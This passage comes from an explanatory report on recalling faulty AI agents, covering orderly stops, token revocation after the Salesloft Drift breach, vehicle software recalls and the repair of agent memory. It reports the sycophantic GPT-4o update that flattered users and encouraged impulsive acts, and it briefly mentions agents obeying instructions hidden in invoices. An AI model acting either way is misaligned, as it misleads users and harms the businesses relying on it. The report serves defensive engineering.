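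Sub-agents can also keep running after the main agent is stopped. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a chain in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, which uses a tool that calls a third. The agents may run on different companies' machines, and stopping the first does not stop the others unless somebody has built a way to pass on the order to stop.

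Half-finished transactions are the hardest to sort out. Suppose the agent sends a payment order to the bank and is stopped before it records the payment in the customer's accounts. The money leaves, but the invoice still looks unpaid, and a clerk may pay it again.

### An orderly stop

An orderly stop has five steps: refuse new tasks, list the current ones, settle each one, cancel the scheduled jobs and revoke the credentials.

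To refuse new tasks, the provider has to close every route through which the agent receives work, including triggers such as an invoice arriving in a mailbox. Suppliers will keep sending invoices, so the invoices need to go to a folder that a person checks. The provider should pause the scheduler at the same time, or a payment could go out while somebody is still listing the tasks under way. It should keep the scheduled jobs for now, because they show what was due.

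The agent's task list is a good starting point for the second step, but it may be incomplete. The provider should check it against the scheduler, the queues, any sub-agents and the records of outside services such as the bank. For each task, the provider needs to know the last confirmed step, the next step, the deadline and who is waiting for the result.

The provider or the customer can then finish a task, pause it or hand it to a person. Finishing makes sense if the fault does not affect the task and little remains to do. A task that can wait should be paused. If a task is urgent but unsafe to leave with the agent, a person should take it over. That person must know what the agent has done, what it has promised to whom, and which of its facts are doubtful. They also need their own login. A clerk who uses the agent's token will lose access when the agent does, at the last step, and until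 then the bank's records will show the clerk's payments as the agent's.

Once every task is finished or has someone responsible for it, the provider can cancel the remaining scheduled jobs, including those held by outside services. It should revoke the agent's credentials last, because finishing, checking or cancelling a payment requires them, as does undoing an earlier action. Afterwards it should try the old tokens to confirm that they no longer work.

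### Stop controls in current agents

Many agents have some kind of stop control, but it may be too crude for this sequence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n had none, although they can act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all agents or retract the deployment. Users of the browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet could not easily intervene before a task had finished.

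These findings concern documentation, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, and the products may have changed since. An agent may well have a stop button that its public documents omit.

The all-or-nothing controls are a more serious problem for a recall, because a customer that has to stop its working agents along with the faulty one will hesitate to stop any. A stop button may also end only the current run and leave in place the trigger that can start another. Six of the business platforms can run agents that start by themselves when, for example, an email arrives or a database changes.

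Tallam proposes finer controls, in a layer outside the model that could intervene at seven points in the agent's work. This layer could pause an action, modify it, defer it until a condition is met, roll it back, escalate it to a person, or narrow the agent's permissions. Deferring would suit a payment awaiting a phone call to the supplier, and escalating is a form of handover. Each decision took less than ten microseconds in Tallam's tests, so speed should not be an obstacle. But Tallam has not yet evaluated the full system on a live agent benchmark, and a fast decision to pause is useful only if the task can safely stop at that point.

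### The minimal risk condition in automated driving

Engineers of driverless cars have a similar problem, because a car that switches off on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition". A driver or the automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This manoeuvre is called the fallback. In one example, the car turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

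For an agent, the equivalent condition would be that nothing happens without a person's approval, and every open task has a known status and somebody responsible for it. The orderly stop is the fallback that brings the agent to this condition.

Under J3016, driving and fallback are separate functions, and a system that can perform one cannot necessarily perform the other. If a catastrophic failure disables the driving system, the vehicle itself makes a controlled stop in its path as a last resort. An agent's stop routine should likewise be independent of the agent. A provider recalling an agent already knows that the agent makes bad decisions, so other software should pause the scheduler and compile the task list.

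The SAE definition depends on what a particular system can do, which could excuse poor design. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) therefore distinguishes the stop a system can achieve from the stop people should expect of it. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, halting in a live traffic lane may be the best the system can do, but the system has still failed because the car could have reached the shoulder. By this test, a provider whose agent keeps no record of its tasks may have no better option than to end the process, but it should still treat the lack of a better option as a design failure.

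Moving to a safer place before stopping can do harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also struck the pedestrian and then tried to pull over, dragging the person forward, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury (NHTSA, 2023). Similarly, an AI agent that finishes its tasks before stopping can cause further harm if those tasks are the source of the danger.

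### How an agent gets access and who can end it

An agent usually works in other systems with access that the deployer has delegated to it. With OAuth, the customer logs in on the other service's own page, so the agent never sees the password, and approves a list of permissions. The service then typically issues the agent a short-lived access token, which it presents with each request, and a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. One approval can therefore give access for months. A simpler method is an API key, which the customer creates in the service's settings and pastes into the agent. The key often has no expiry date.

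Both kinds of credential can remain valid after the agent stops running. Deleting the agent removes at most its own copy of the credential, and the service will often accept a token from anyone who presents it.

The deployer can usually revoke a token in the outside service's settings, and the service can revoke tokens for one customer or for all. The provider may be able to cancel many OAuth tokens at once by replacing the client key that identifies its software to the service, but it usually can't cancel an API key that a customer created. A revoked access token may keep working until it expires, because some services check only its signature and expiry date.

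Sub-agents may hold their own tokens, which somebody has to find and revoke separately. In Tallam's design, a sub-agent would have a permission only while every earlier member of the delegation chain still held it, so a permission that expired at the top would also expire for everyone below.

### The Salesloft Drift case

Drift is a chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, stored tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens to copy data from those systems. The companies involved had to end one product's access to many customers' systems, which an agent recall would also require.

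The security firm Mandiant investigated the intrusion for Salesloft, whose *Trust Center* summarises the findings. Between March and June 2025 the intruder entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloaded material from it. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, found that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems.

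Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentioned only "a small number" of customers, which may be accurate as a share of all Salesforce customers.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token that linked Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft asked administrators to log in and reconnect, and said, wrongly, that customers who had not linked the two products were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled its own connection to Drift and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The same day, Salesforce cut off Drift and then all of Salesloft's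 other products.

In hindsight, it was too early to ask customers to reconnect. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, so customers who followed the advice gave new tokens to a system that Salesloft had not yet secured. An agent's provider should find out how its tokens leaked before it asks for new ones.

Salesloft took Drift offline at 6 a.m. Eastern time on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, though some integrations were not yet restored. Salesforce had reconnected Salesloft's other products on 7 September but kept Drift disabled. Taking Drift offline did not cancel the API keys that customers had created, and customers still had much other work to do, as the table shows.

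| Credential | Who revoked or replaced it | What customers still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce | Log in again to reconnect, and check their logs for the intruder |
| OAuth tokens for Drift Email | Google, for the affected users | Investigate the connected mailboxes |
| Other OAuth tokens | Salesloft, by replacing its client keys | Check the connected systems, and wait for each integration to return |
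| API keys | Each customer, in the other service's settings | Create a new key and enter it in Drift |
| Passwords and keys in the stolen data | Each customer | Search their own records for them and replace every one |

Notification was also incomplete. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notice that it was affected, but its own investigation found one exposed email account. Tenable, a security company, replaced its potentially compromised credentials and removed Drift from Salesforce.

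The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) concluded that companies should treat AI agents as high-trust integrations, grant them the fewest permissions possible, and review their access regularly. These reviews would also shorten a recall by leaving fewer forgotten tokens to revoke.

### When to cut access at once

If a thief has the agent's credentials, as in the Drift case, the deployer or the service should revoke them immediately, because the thief could still use them after the agent is stopped. They should also revoke the credentials immediately if the agent is doing irreversible harm faster than people can sort its tasks, or if nobody can tell the harmful tasks from the sound ones.

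The outside service can often act fastest because it doesn't need customers to cooperate. In June 2026, Salesforce disabled Klue's app for every organisation that used it, after unusual activity that may have exposed some customers' data (Salesforce, 2026).

But cutting off access suddenly can disrupt products that have not been compromised. Salesforce disconnected all of Salesloft's products as a precaution, although the investigation had found no malicious activity in the main Salesloft platform. For ten days those products could not record activity in Salesforce or import records from it, and sales forecasts were unavailable. According to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), customers had to reconcile their Salesloft and Salesforce records before the connection could resume. Salesloft's AI agents kept working throughout the disconnection, using data from before it began. An agent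 that loses its credentials may therefore keep producing increasingly outdated results, so the provider also needs to stop it from accepting new tasks.

Under the invented figures used earlier, the expected harm from the defective version of the accounts-payable agent is $600 per customer over 14 days, or about $1.80 an hour. An orderly stop that took two hours and left payments running would cost about $3.60 per customer, or roughly $30,000 across the 8,500 hosted customers. That might be acceptable if a sudden cut would leave many payments in an unknown state. But businesses tend to pay invoices in batches, so the harm is not spread evenly over time. If the day's batch is due to go out in ten minutes, the provider should block payments first and compile the list afterwards.

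Separate tokens make this choice much easier. If the agent has one token for making payments and another for reading bank statements, the customer can revoke the payment token immediately and keep the other to find out which payments went through.

### Sorting the pending payments

Suppose the provider pauses the agent for Mercer Foods, the invented customer in the supplier notice, on the morning of 1 June, with forty payments pending. From 3 March to 31 May, the defective version accepted changes to bank details without checking them, so the main question about each payment is whether its destination account changed in that period.

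| Pending payments | Number | Decision | Next step |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Account unchanged since before 3 March | 30 | Finish | Pay on the due date |
| Account changed, and the supplier has confirmed it by phone | 2 | Finish | Record who confirmed it and when |
| Account changed, and nobody has reached the supplier | 5 | Hold | Call the suppliers, starting with the earliest due date |
| Order sent to the bank, but no reply recorded | 1 | Hold | Ask the bank whether it has paid, and do not send the order again |
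| Account changed, and the supplier says it is not theirs | 2 | Cancel | Pay the correct account instead |

Mercer can finish 32 of the 40 payments, so most of its suppliers will notice nothing. A cancelled payment still leaves an unpaid invoice, which somebody must put back in the queue with the right account number. Pausing the agent does not stop an order the bank already has, so if Mercer wants to hold or cancel one, it has to ask the bank to do so.

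The provider also needs to sort the agent's queued emails. It should stop any that tell suppliers to expect the eight payments that Mercer holds or cancels, and release those for the two confirmed accounts only after Mercer has paid.

The 1,200 self-hosted customers would have to do this sorting themselves. The provider could help by shipping the corrected version with a tool that lists pending payments and marks every account changed since 3 March. The tool should run before the agent can send anything. When Salesloft was preparing to restore Drift, it warned customers that systems it was switching on for tests might send automated notifications, and asked them to ignore these. A payment agent that restarts with a full queue could do more harm, because it could send real money.

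## Replacing or rolling back the agent's software

After stopping the agent and sorting its pending work, the provider can install a newly written version of the software or roll back to an earlier version that did not have the fault. A rollback is usually quicker because the old version already exists. It is also riskier than it looks, because the agent's stored data and connected tools have changed since that version was current.

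### The steps of an over-the-air update

A careful provider builds, tests and signs the new version, then releases it to a small group. It watches the results before widening the release, and confirms each installation. It also decides in advance what should happen if an installation fails.

The build should contain the repair and as little else as possible, since any extra change could also be the cause if something goes wrong. Waymo's correction for the school-bus fault included other changes to how its cars behave around stopped school buses, which makes it harder to tell how much the repair itself helped.

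Testing has to show that the new version fixes the fault without breaking something else. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule for agents that modify themselves, which also suits corrections made by a provider. The new version must improve by a set margin on at least one chosen goal, lose no more than a set margin on any protected ability, and pass every mandatory check. For the accounts-payable agent, the goal could be catching forged changes of bank details, and the protected ability could be paying genuine invoices on time.

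Lonkar also requires fresh test cases, because a developer who has tuned a repair on certain examples learns little by testing it on them again. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, which requires about 15,000 cases to rule out a two-point drop in performance with 95% confidence, even if the two versions score the same in the test. Other methods often need fewer. A provider with 8,500 hosted customers could replay past invoices to get enough cases, if its contracts allow that. Lonkar has not tried the rule on a real agent.

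Signing protects the update on its way to the customer. The provider computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the customer's machine checks the signature before installing the update. The check fails if somebody has altered the file or if it came from another sender. A faulty update still passes if the provider signed it.

Engineers call the release to a small group a canary release. The smaller the group, the more likely it is to miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of customers, a random group of 85 has only a 57% chance of including anyone affected. With 300 customers, the chance rises to 95%. The provider still has to notice the fault among everything else that happens to those customers, so it should decide beforehand what to measure and which results would halt the release.

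### What UN Regulation 156 requires when an update fails

Many of these steps are legally required for cars. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets conditions for approving vehicles whose software can change. It has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all newly produced vehicles since July 2024, according to the software company itemis. It applies in the EU and several other markets, but not in the United States.

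According to Intecs Solutions' (2021) summary of the rules, a car manufacturer must protect the authenticity and integrity of its updates. It must also record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed testing. Before an over-the-air update, the owner must be able to find out what will change, how long the installation will take and which functions will be unavailable. If installing the update while the car is being driven could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive it during installation. Afterwards, the owner must be able to find out whether the update succeeded.

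A vehicle can start an update only if it has enough power to finish. If the update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous version or else enter a safe state. Zastrow (2021) lists the rollback requirement in a presentation for the car maker Stellantis. The regulation defines a safe state as an operating mode after a failure "without an unreasonable level of risk" (Glama's copy of the text).

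A failed update can leave a machine safe but unusable. On some Volvo and Mack trucks, a critical failure during an over-the-air update leaves the starter blocked until somebody releases it with a diagnostic tool, according to Volvo's *No Start Condition After Over The Air Programing* (2026). This prevents the truck from being driven with half-installed software, but the driver may be far from a workshop.

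Returning to the previous version is sensible in an ordinary update because that version worked, but in a recall it is often the defective one, so returning to it automatically brings the danger back. An agent's provider should therefore define a safe state to return to before it sends the correction. For the accounts-payable agent, this could be the old version with payments to changed accounts on hold. On the earlier invented figures, that would mean $130 of expected harm per customer over two weeks. Disabling the agent, the closest equivalent to a truck that won't start, would mean $740.

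### Tesla's owners and Waymo's fleet

In 2024 Tesla recalled 1,849,638 cars because their software might not detect an unlatched hood, which could open while the car was moving and block the driver's view. The remedy was an over-the-air update. The table shows the progress Tesla reported in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

| Report | Quarter | Cars remedied | Share | Cars left |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
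| First | July–September 2024 | 1,662,188 | 89.9% | 187,450 |
| Second | October–December 2024 | 1,807,953 | 97.7% | 41,685 |
| Fourth | April–June 2025 | 1,825,442 | 98.7% | 24,196 |
| Sixth | October–December 2025 | 1,832,045 | 99.0% | 17,593 |
| Eighth | April–June 2026 | 1,836,632 | 99.3% | 13,006 |

Tesla began sending letters to owners on 22 September 2024, near the end of the first quarter in the table, so most owners probably had the repair before the letter arrived. Repairs have since slowed to 1,616 cars in the most recent quarter, and at that pace Tesla would need another two years to finish.

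Tesla's recall will probably never reach every car, because some of the 13,006 unrepaired cars no longer exist. Tesla reported none as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of 1.8 million cars over two years. Other cars may have no internet connection, or their owners may keep postponing the installation. The completion rate is far above the 73.4% average for 2024 vehicle recalls, but the repair was unusually easy to accept because it was free and needed no appointment.

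Waymo doesn't have to wait for car owners to install an update. It decided on 30 October 2025 to send out its school-bus correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and every affected car had it 18 days later. In June 2026, after some of its vehicles had driven into freeway construction zones, it updated 3,871 vehicles in 13 days, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Both updates covered far fewer cars than Tesla's recall, so their speed is better evidence about the effect of who decides on installation than about the technology.

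Waymo can act even faster by limiting where its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road, slowed down, and kept going. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep all 3,791 vehicles away from higher-speed roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

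The construction-zone recall shows the danger of lifting such a limit early. After six cases in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving in April until it had improved how its operations handled freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes.

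Part of a problem may remain even after a correction has reached every vehicle. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded further violations by Waymo cars after the school-bus correction, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement".

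The January case had a different immediate cause. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A corrected payment agent could fail in the same way if it holds a suspicious payment and a hurried clerk releases it. The provider's tests should therefore include the person who responds to the agent's queries.

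### Updates that cause defects

Waymo traced the school-bus fault itself to an update that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, though some of the code behind the fault was older. The company deployed the update widely in mid-September 2025, and the first known case occurred on 22 September.

An over-the-air update to Jeep's Wrangler 4xe hybrids could make a control unit reset while the car was moving, which cut the drive power without warning. The manufacturer, FCA US, began receiving reports of the problem on 10 October 2025. On 14 October NHTSA phoned FCA to say it had received more than 200 complaints, and FCA opened an investigation the same day. It decided on a recall two days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). FCA knew of no accidents or injuries.

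FCA's update records helped by showing which 24,238 vehicles had received the software. The company changed a setting on its servers to prevent the loss of power while it worked on a final remedy. But reports of the fault had come from customers, online forums and two governments' complaint lines before FCA opened its investigation, which suggests that nobody was watching the right signals closely enough after the release.

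Ford's case involved far fewer cars but took longer to fix. Ford's *Important Safety Recall Reminder* (2026) blames an incorrect brake calibration file, deployed over the air, that could disable power brake assistance, anti-lock braking and stability control on some 2021 Mustang Mach-Es. Ford recalled 50 of these cars in October 2024. It recalled eight of them again in August 2025 because dealers had repaired them incorrectly, according to NHTSA's *Loss of Power Brake Assist* (2025). Ford was still sending reminders to owners of unrepaired cars in February 2026.

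Ford's *Safety Recall 25S81* (2025) explains that the company's records listed the eight repairs as successful although the cars might not have the correct software. Ford had already found the same problem elsewhere, and late in 2024 it began an audit that compared the software on each car with the version the recall required.

In two recalls of the Mach-E, 98.6% of recorded repairs had left the car with the right software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-130* (2025). Ford found that the dealers' service tool had failed to load the correct software in the other cases. The share was 97.7% and 91.6% in two other recalls. In another two, it was 94.1% and 86.1%, according to Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination*. At 86.1%, about one in seven owners had been told that a dangerous fault was fixed when it wasn't.

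Since January 2025 Ford has required dealers to verify the software and obtain an approval code for many such repairs, but the backlog has been large. In 2026 Ford recalled more than 125,000 vehicles, some because its records wrongly showed earlier repairs as complete (IBTimes UK, *Ford Recall 2026*, 2026).

An agent's provider can make the mistake of counting downloads, or commands sent, as installations. It should read the version from the running agent and then test the agent's behaviour, for example by sending it a forged request to change an invented supplier's bank details. The test matters because an agent can report the right version number and still use an old settings file.

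### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, four days after it reached all users. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing a ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the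 service stable and avoid new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a training signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

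In OpenAI's checks before release, the model did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the required tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

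The small trial failed because it measured users' ratings, among other things, and the fault made answers more pleasing, so the fault could register as an improvement. An accounts-payable provider could make the same mistake if it judged a release by how quickly suppliers were paid and how rarely customers were interrupted, because a version that accepted every change of bank details would score very well.

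OpenAI responded by making behaviour problems a reason to block a release, adding sycophancy tests and planning an optional early trial for some users. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be small.

Rollback suited this case because the faulty version had been live for only a few days and the previous one had been in use until then. It was still incomplete, because restoring the old model does not by itself change ChatGPT's stored memory of a user, which OpenAI had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases. It also could not undo impulsive decisions that people had already acted on.

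### Why the agent's parts must match

An agent's behaviour depends on several parts that may change at different times. *The Rollback That Couldn't*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes a hypothetical company that restores last week's instructions after its agent invents refund amounts. The old instructions tell the agent to call a tool that another team has since renamed. They also cause it to treat summaries that the newer version stored in memory as orders from the user. The agent gets worse, although each part works on its own.

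The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. If the model, instructions, tools and memory format each exist in an old and a new version, there are 16 combinations, and the provider may have tested only two, all old and all new. Reverting one part of the new set creates one of the other 14.

Some mismatches produce an error message, but the expensive ones may not. An old version of the accounts-payable agent might send amounts in dollars to a payment tool that now expects cents, so a supplier owed $8,200 would get $82. Memory can cause a subtler failure. If the corrected version, 4.3, stores a new account number with the label "awaiting confirmation" and the provider then returns to version 4.1, which does not recognise that label, the agent may pay the unconfirmed account immediately.

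The blog post adds that a tool's behaviour can change while its name and inputs stay the same. For instance, a supplier search might switch from approximate to exact matching, and an agent that relied on the old behaviour would start to miss suppliers whose names are spelled slightly differently.

A provider can avoid most of these problems by giving the agent's model, instructions, tools and memory format a single release number and recording the exact version of each. For a hosted model, the record should name a dated version, because a general name may later point to a newer model. The record should also include the logic that coordinates the agent's work and the constraints on what it may do, both of which Lonkar counts as parts of an agent's configuration.

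The provider may not control the agent's tools. A bank, for example, will not bring back last month's interface for one customer's agent. The provider may be able to restore an old copy of the agent's memory, but this would also erase every genuine invoice and supplier added since. The provider therefore often has to adapt the old instructions to the current tools and memory. It should then test the result as a new release, which takes up much of the time that rolling back was meant to save.

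### Old versions and old security flaws

A rollback also removes every security fix made since the old version. Suppose version 4.1 properly checked changes to bank details but obeyed instructions hidden in invoices, and version 4.2 fixed that flaw but accidentally dropped the check. Returning to 4.1 would restore both the check and the flaw. Attackers may know about the flaw by then, particularly if the provider described it when releasing 4.2.

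Somebody who can interfere with an agent's updates could send it an old, vulnerable version of its software. Checking the signature wouldn't prevent this, because the provider really did sign that version. Phones and other devices guard against this attack by refusing any version older than the one they have. An agent should do the same, but then its provider can't roll back in an emergency unless it has planned for that. A good solution is to release the old behaviour with the later security fixes under a higher version number.

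A new version is therefore the better choice for the accounts-payable agent, because the defective version ran for 90 days, long enough for memory, tools and security repairs to change a great deal. If the provider had noticed the fault on the second day, a rollback would probably have been better.

### Updating the accounts-payable agent

The hold on changed accounts gives the provider time to test. In the earlier invented example, adding version 4.3 to the hold prevents only another $10 of expected harm per customer over two weeks, so each day of delay costs about $6,000 across the 8,500 hosted customers. Without the hold, each day would cost about $109,000, and the provider would be under great pressure to skip the small-group release.

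| Step | 8,500 hosted customers | 1,200 self-hosted customers |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Provider turns on the hold for everyone on the first day | Customers turn on the hold after the provider's notice |
| Test | Replay past invoices, with forged changes of bank details added | Repeat the tests with the banks and accounting tools that customers use most |
| Small group | 300 customers with different banks, for two days | Volunteers who can report problems quickly |
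| Widen | 2,000 customers for two days, then the rest | Offer a signed update to everyone, and install it automatically where customers allow it |
| Confirm | Read the version and send a forged change to each agent | Installer runs the same test and reports the result |
| If it fails | Keep version 4.2 with the hold on | Keep version 4.2 with the hold on, or block payments if the hold does not work |

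The provider should set its stopping conditions before the small-group release begins. It could halt the release after any payment to an unconfirmed account, or if the new version wrongly holds more than 2% of genuine payments. Customers should issue new credentials only after the installation has passed its test.

How many self-hosted customers get the update depends mostly on whether it installs itself. Tesla's recall shows how widely an over-the-air update can be installed when owners have little to do. In one study, only about a quarter of patients had the Abbott pacemaker update, which required a clinic visit. In the earlier invented example, where 25% of self-hosted customers acted, the average expected harm was $480 per customer. If 90% installed version 4.3 with the hold at the start of the two weeks, it would be $168, a difference of about $374,000 across the 1,200 customers. Neither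 rate comes from software agents, and a business may be slower than a car owner to accept changes to a system that pays its bills.

Customers have good reason to be wary of automatic updates, which could break connections they built themselves. Anyone who stole the provider's signing key could also send malicious software to every customer at once. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires automatic security updates to be on by default where appropriate, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. A payment agent's provider could let customers postpone version 4.3 for a few days, as long as the hold stays on.

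Automatic updates could also help the 300 customers who bought through resellers, if their copies check the provider's server for new versions. The provider could then send them version 4.3 with an installer that turns on the hold.

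## Repairing the agent's memory

Installing version 4.3 of the accounts-payable agent doesn't remove what version 4.2 stored in memory. Customers can't keep changed accounts on hold forever, and before they lift the hold, the provider has to find the false items in the agent's memory and everything the agent has since derived from them.

### How one false item spreads

An agent writes much of its long-term memory itself. Mem0, an open-source memory system, shows a language model the latest messages and related older memories. The model then writes new facts and summaries, which appear in later prompts and are used to write further memories. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant a new door code. The agent copies the code into a fact and a summary of the day, and a week later into a profile based on that summary. If Alice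 deletes her message, the code remains in all three.

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 such secrets in ten long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memory. The model copied 60 of them exactly into facts or summaries. When the researchers made the original messages permanently unreadable, even to someone with all the files and current encryption keys, 67 of the secrets still leaked, wholly or in part, through the model's copies.

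An agent can also repeat what its user has deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared two matched copies of an agent. One stored a secret, summarised its memory and then deleted the original record, while the other never received the secret. When asked one direct question, the first copy revealed the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar kinds of secret. The second copy never did. The summaries in this test repeated the records word for word, so it is unsurprising that the secrets survived.

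In a second experiment, which is more worrying for a recall, Saleh and colleagues stored each code only as three labelled parts, with a rule for joining them. The full code appeared nowhere in the memory, but three models still reconstructed it in 62–99% of cases. A provider can't clean an agent's memory just by searching for a thief's account number, because the agent may store the bank code and the rest of the number separately.

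In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured what they call a forgetting residue score, the share of planted codes that an attacker can still extract after deletion. In tests on 50 chat histories, an attacker could recover about 20% of the codes from summaries, whether or not the researchers had deleted the original text. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, deleting them or blacking out the code each reduced the score to zero. Like the other deletion tests, this one used artificial codes, which are easy to search for. A false belief that the agent has paraphrased would be harder to find.

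Learned procedures can spread a fault further, because an agent that follows a bad procedure may learn new bad ones from the results. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) studied agents that turn past work into reusable procedures called skills. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026), removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it.

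Telling an agent to forget is unreliable. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), Mem0, used with one recent model, scored 8.5% for forgetting what users had asked it to forget. Marking a fact as invalid is not enough either. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement. None enforced the revocation by default, and the revoked policy could rank above its replacement in searches and lead agents to act unsafely. A provider that keeps the false items as evidence should therefore move them to a store the agent can't read.

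### Reset, snapshot or selective repair

A provider can erase the whole memory, restore a copy from before the fault, or repair only the affected items. Selective repair depends on provenance, the record of which earlier items each stored item came from.

| Method | What it needs | What the customer loses | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Supplier records outside the agent | Everything the agent has learned | Staff make new mistakes when they re-enter details |
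| Snapshot | A copy of the memory from before 3 March | Everything stored since then, unless the agent can relearn it | Deleted data comes back |
| Selective repair | Provenance for every stored item | Affected items that nobody can rebuild | A missing link leaves a false item in use |

Restoring a snapshot is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how the fault spread, but it also undoes legitimate changes made since the snapshot. If a customer deleted a former supplier's data or withdrew an employee's access in April, restoring a snapshot from 2 March would reverse those changes. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to reflect every later deletion and change of access.

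A snapshot may also miss part of the agent's state. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) shows that the model can keep using cached results of its earlier computations even after a correct rollback of the agent's records. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) cites a bug report titled "Rewound turns still stored in long-term memory" for a Google toolkit for building agents. The provider should clear the caches and restart the agent after any restoration.

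Another option is to restore a snapshot and then repeat the later work without the bad input. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) did this within an agent's running session and processed up to nine times fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) than a full reset. The further back the bad input was, the more processing the repair required, so the reduction would be much smaller for a fault that began 90 days ago.

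### MemoRepair

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, published a method for selective repair in May 2026. Its input is a set of items known to be bad, called the roots, and a graph that links each stored item to the items derived from it. The method has five steps:

1. Follow the links from the roots to find every item that depends on them, directly or indirectly.
2. Withdraw all these items at once, so that the agent can't use them during the repair.
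3. Decide for each one whether to recompute it, rewrite it from sound sources or remove it for good.
4. Choose which items are worth rebuilding, and rebuild each one after the items it needs.
5. Test the rebuilt items and return only those that pass to the agent. Failed items stay withdrawn, as does anything that needs them.

The links must show that one item contributed to another, because two notes about the same supplier may look alike even if neither influenced the other.

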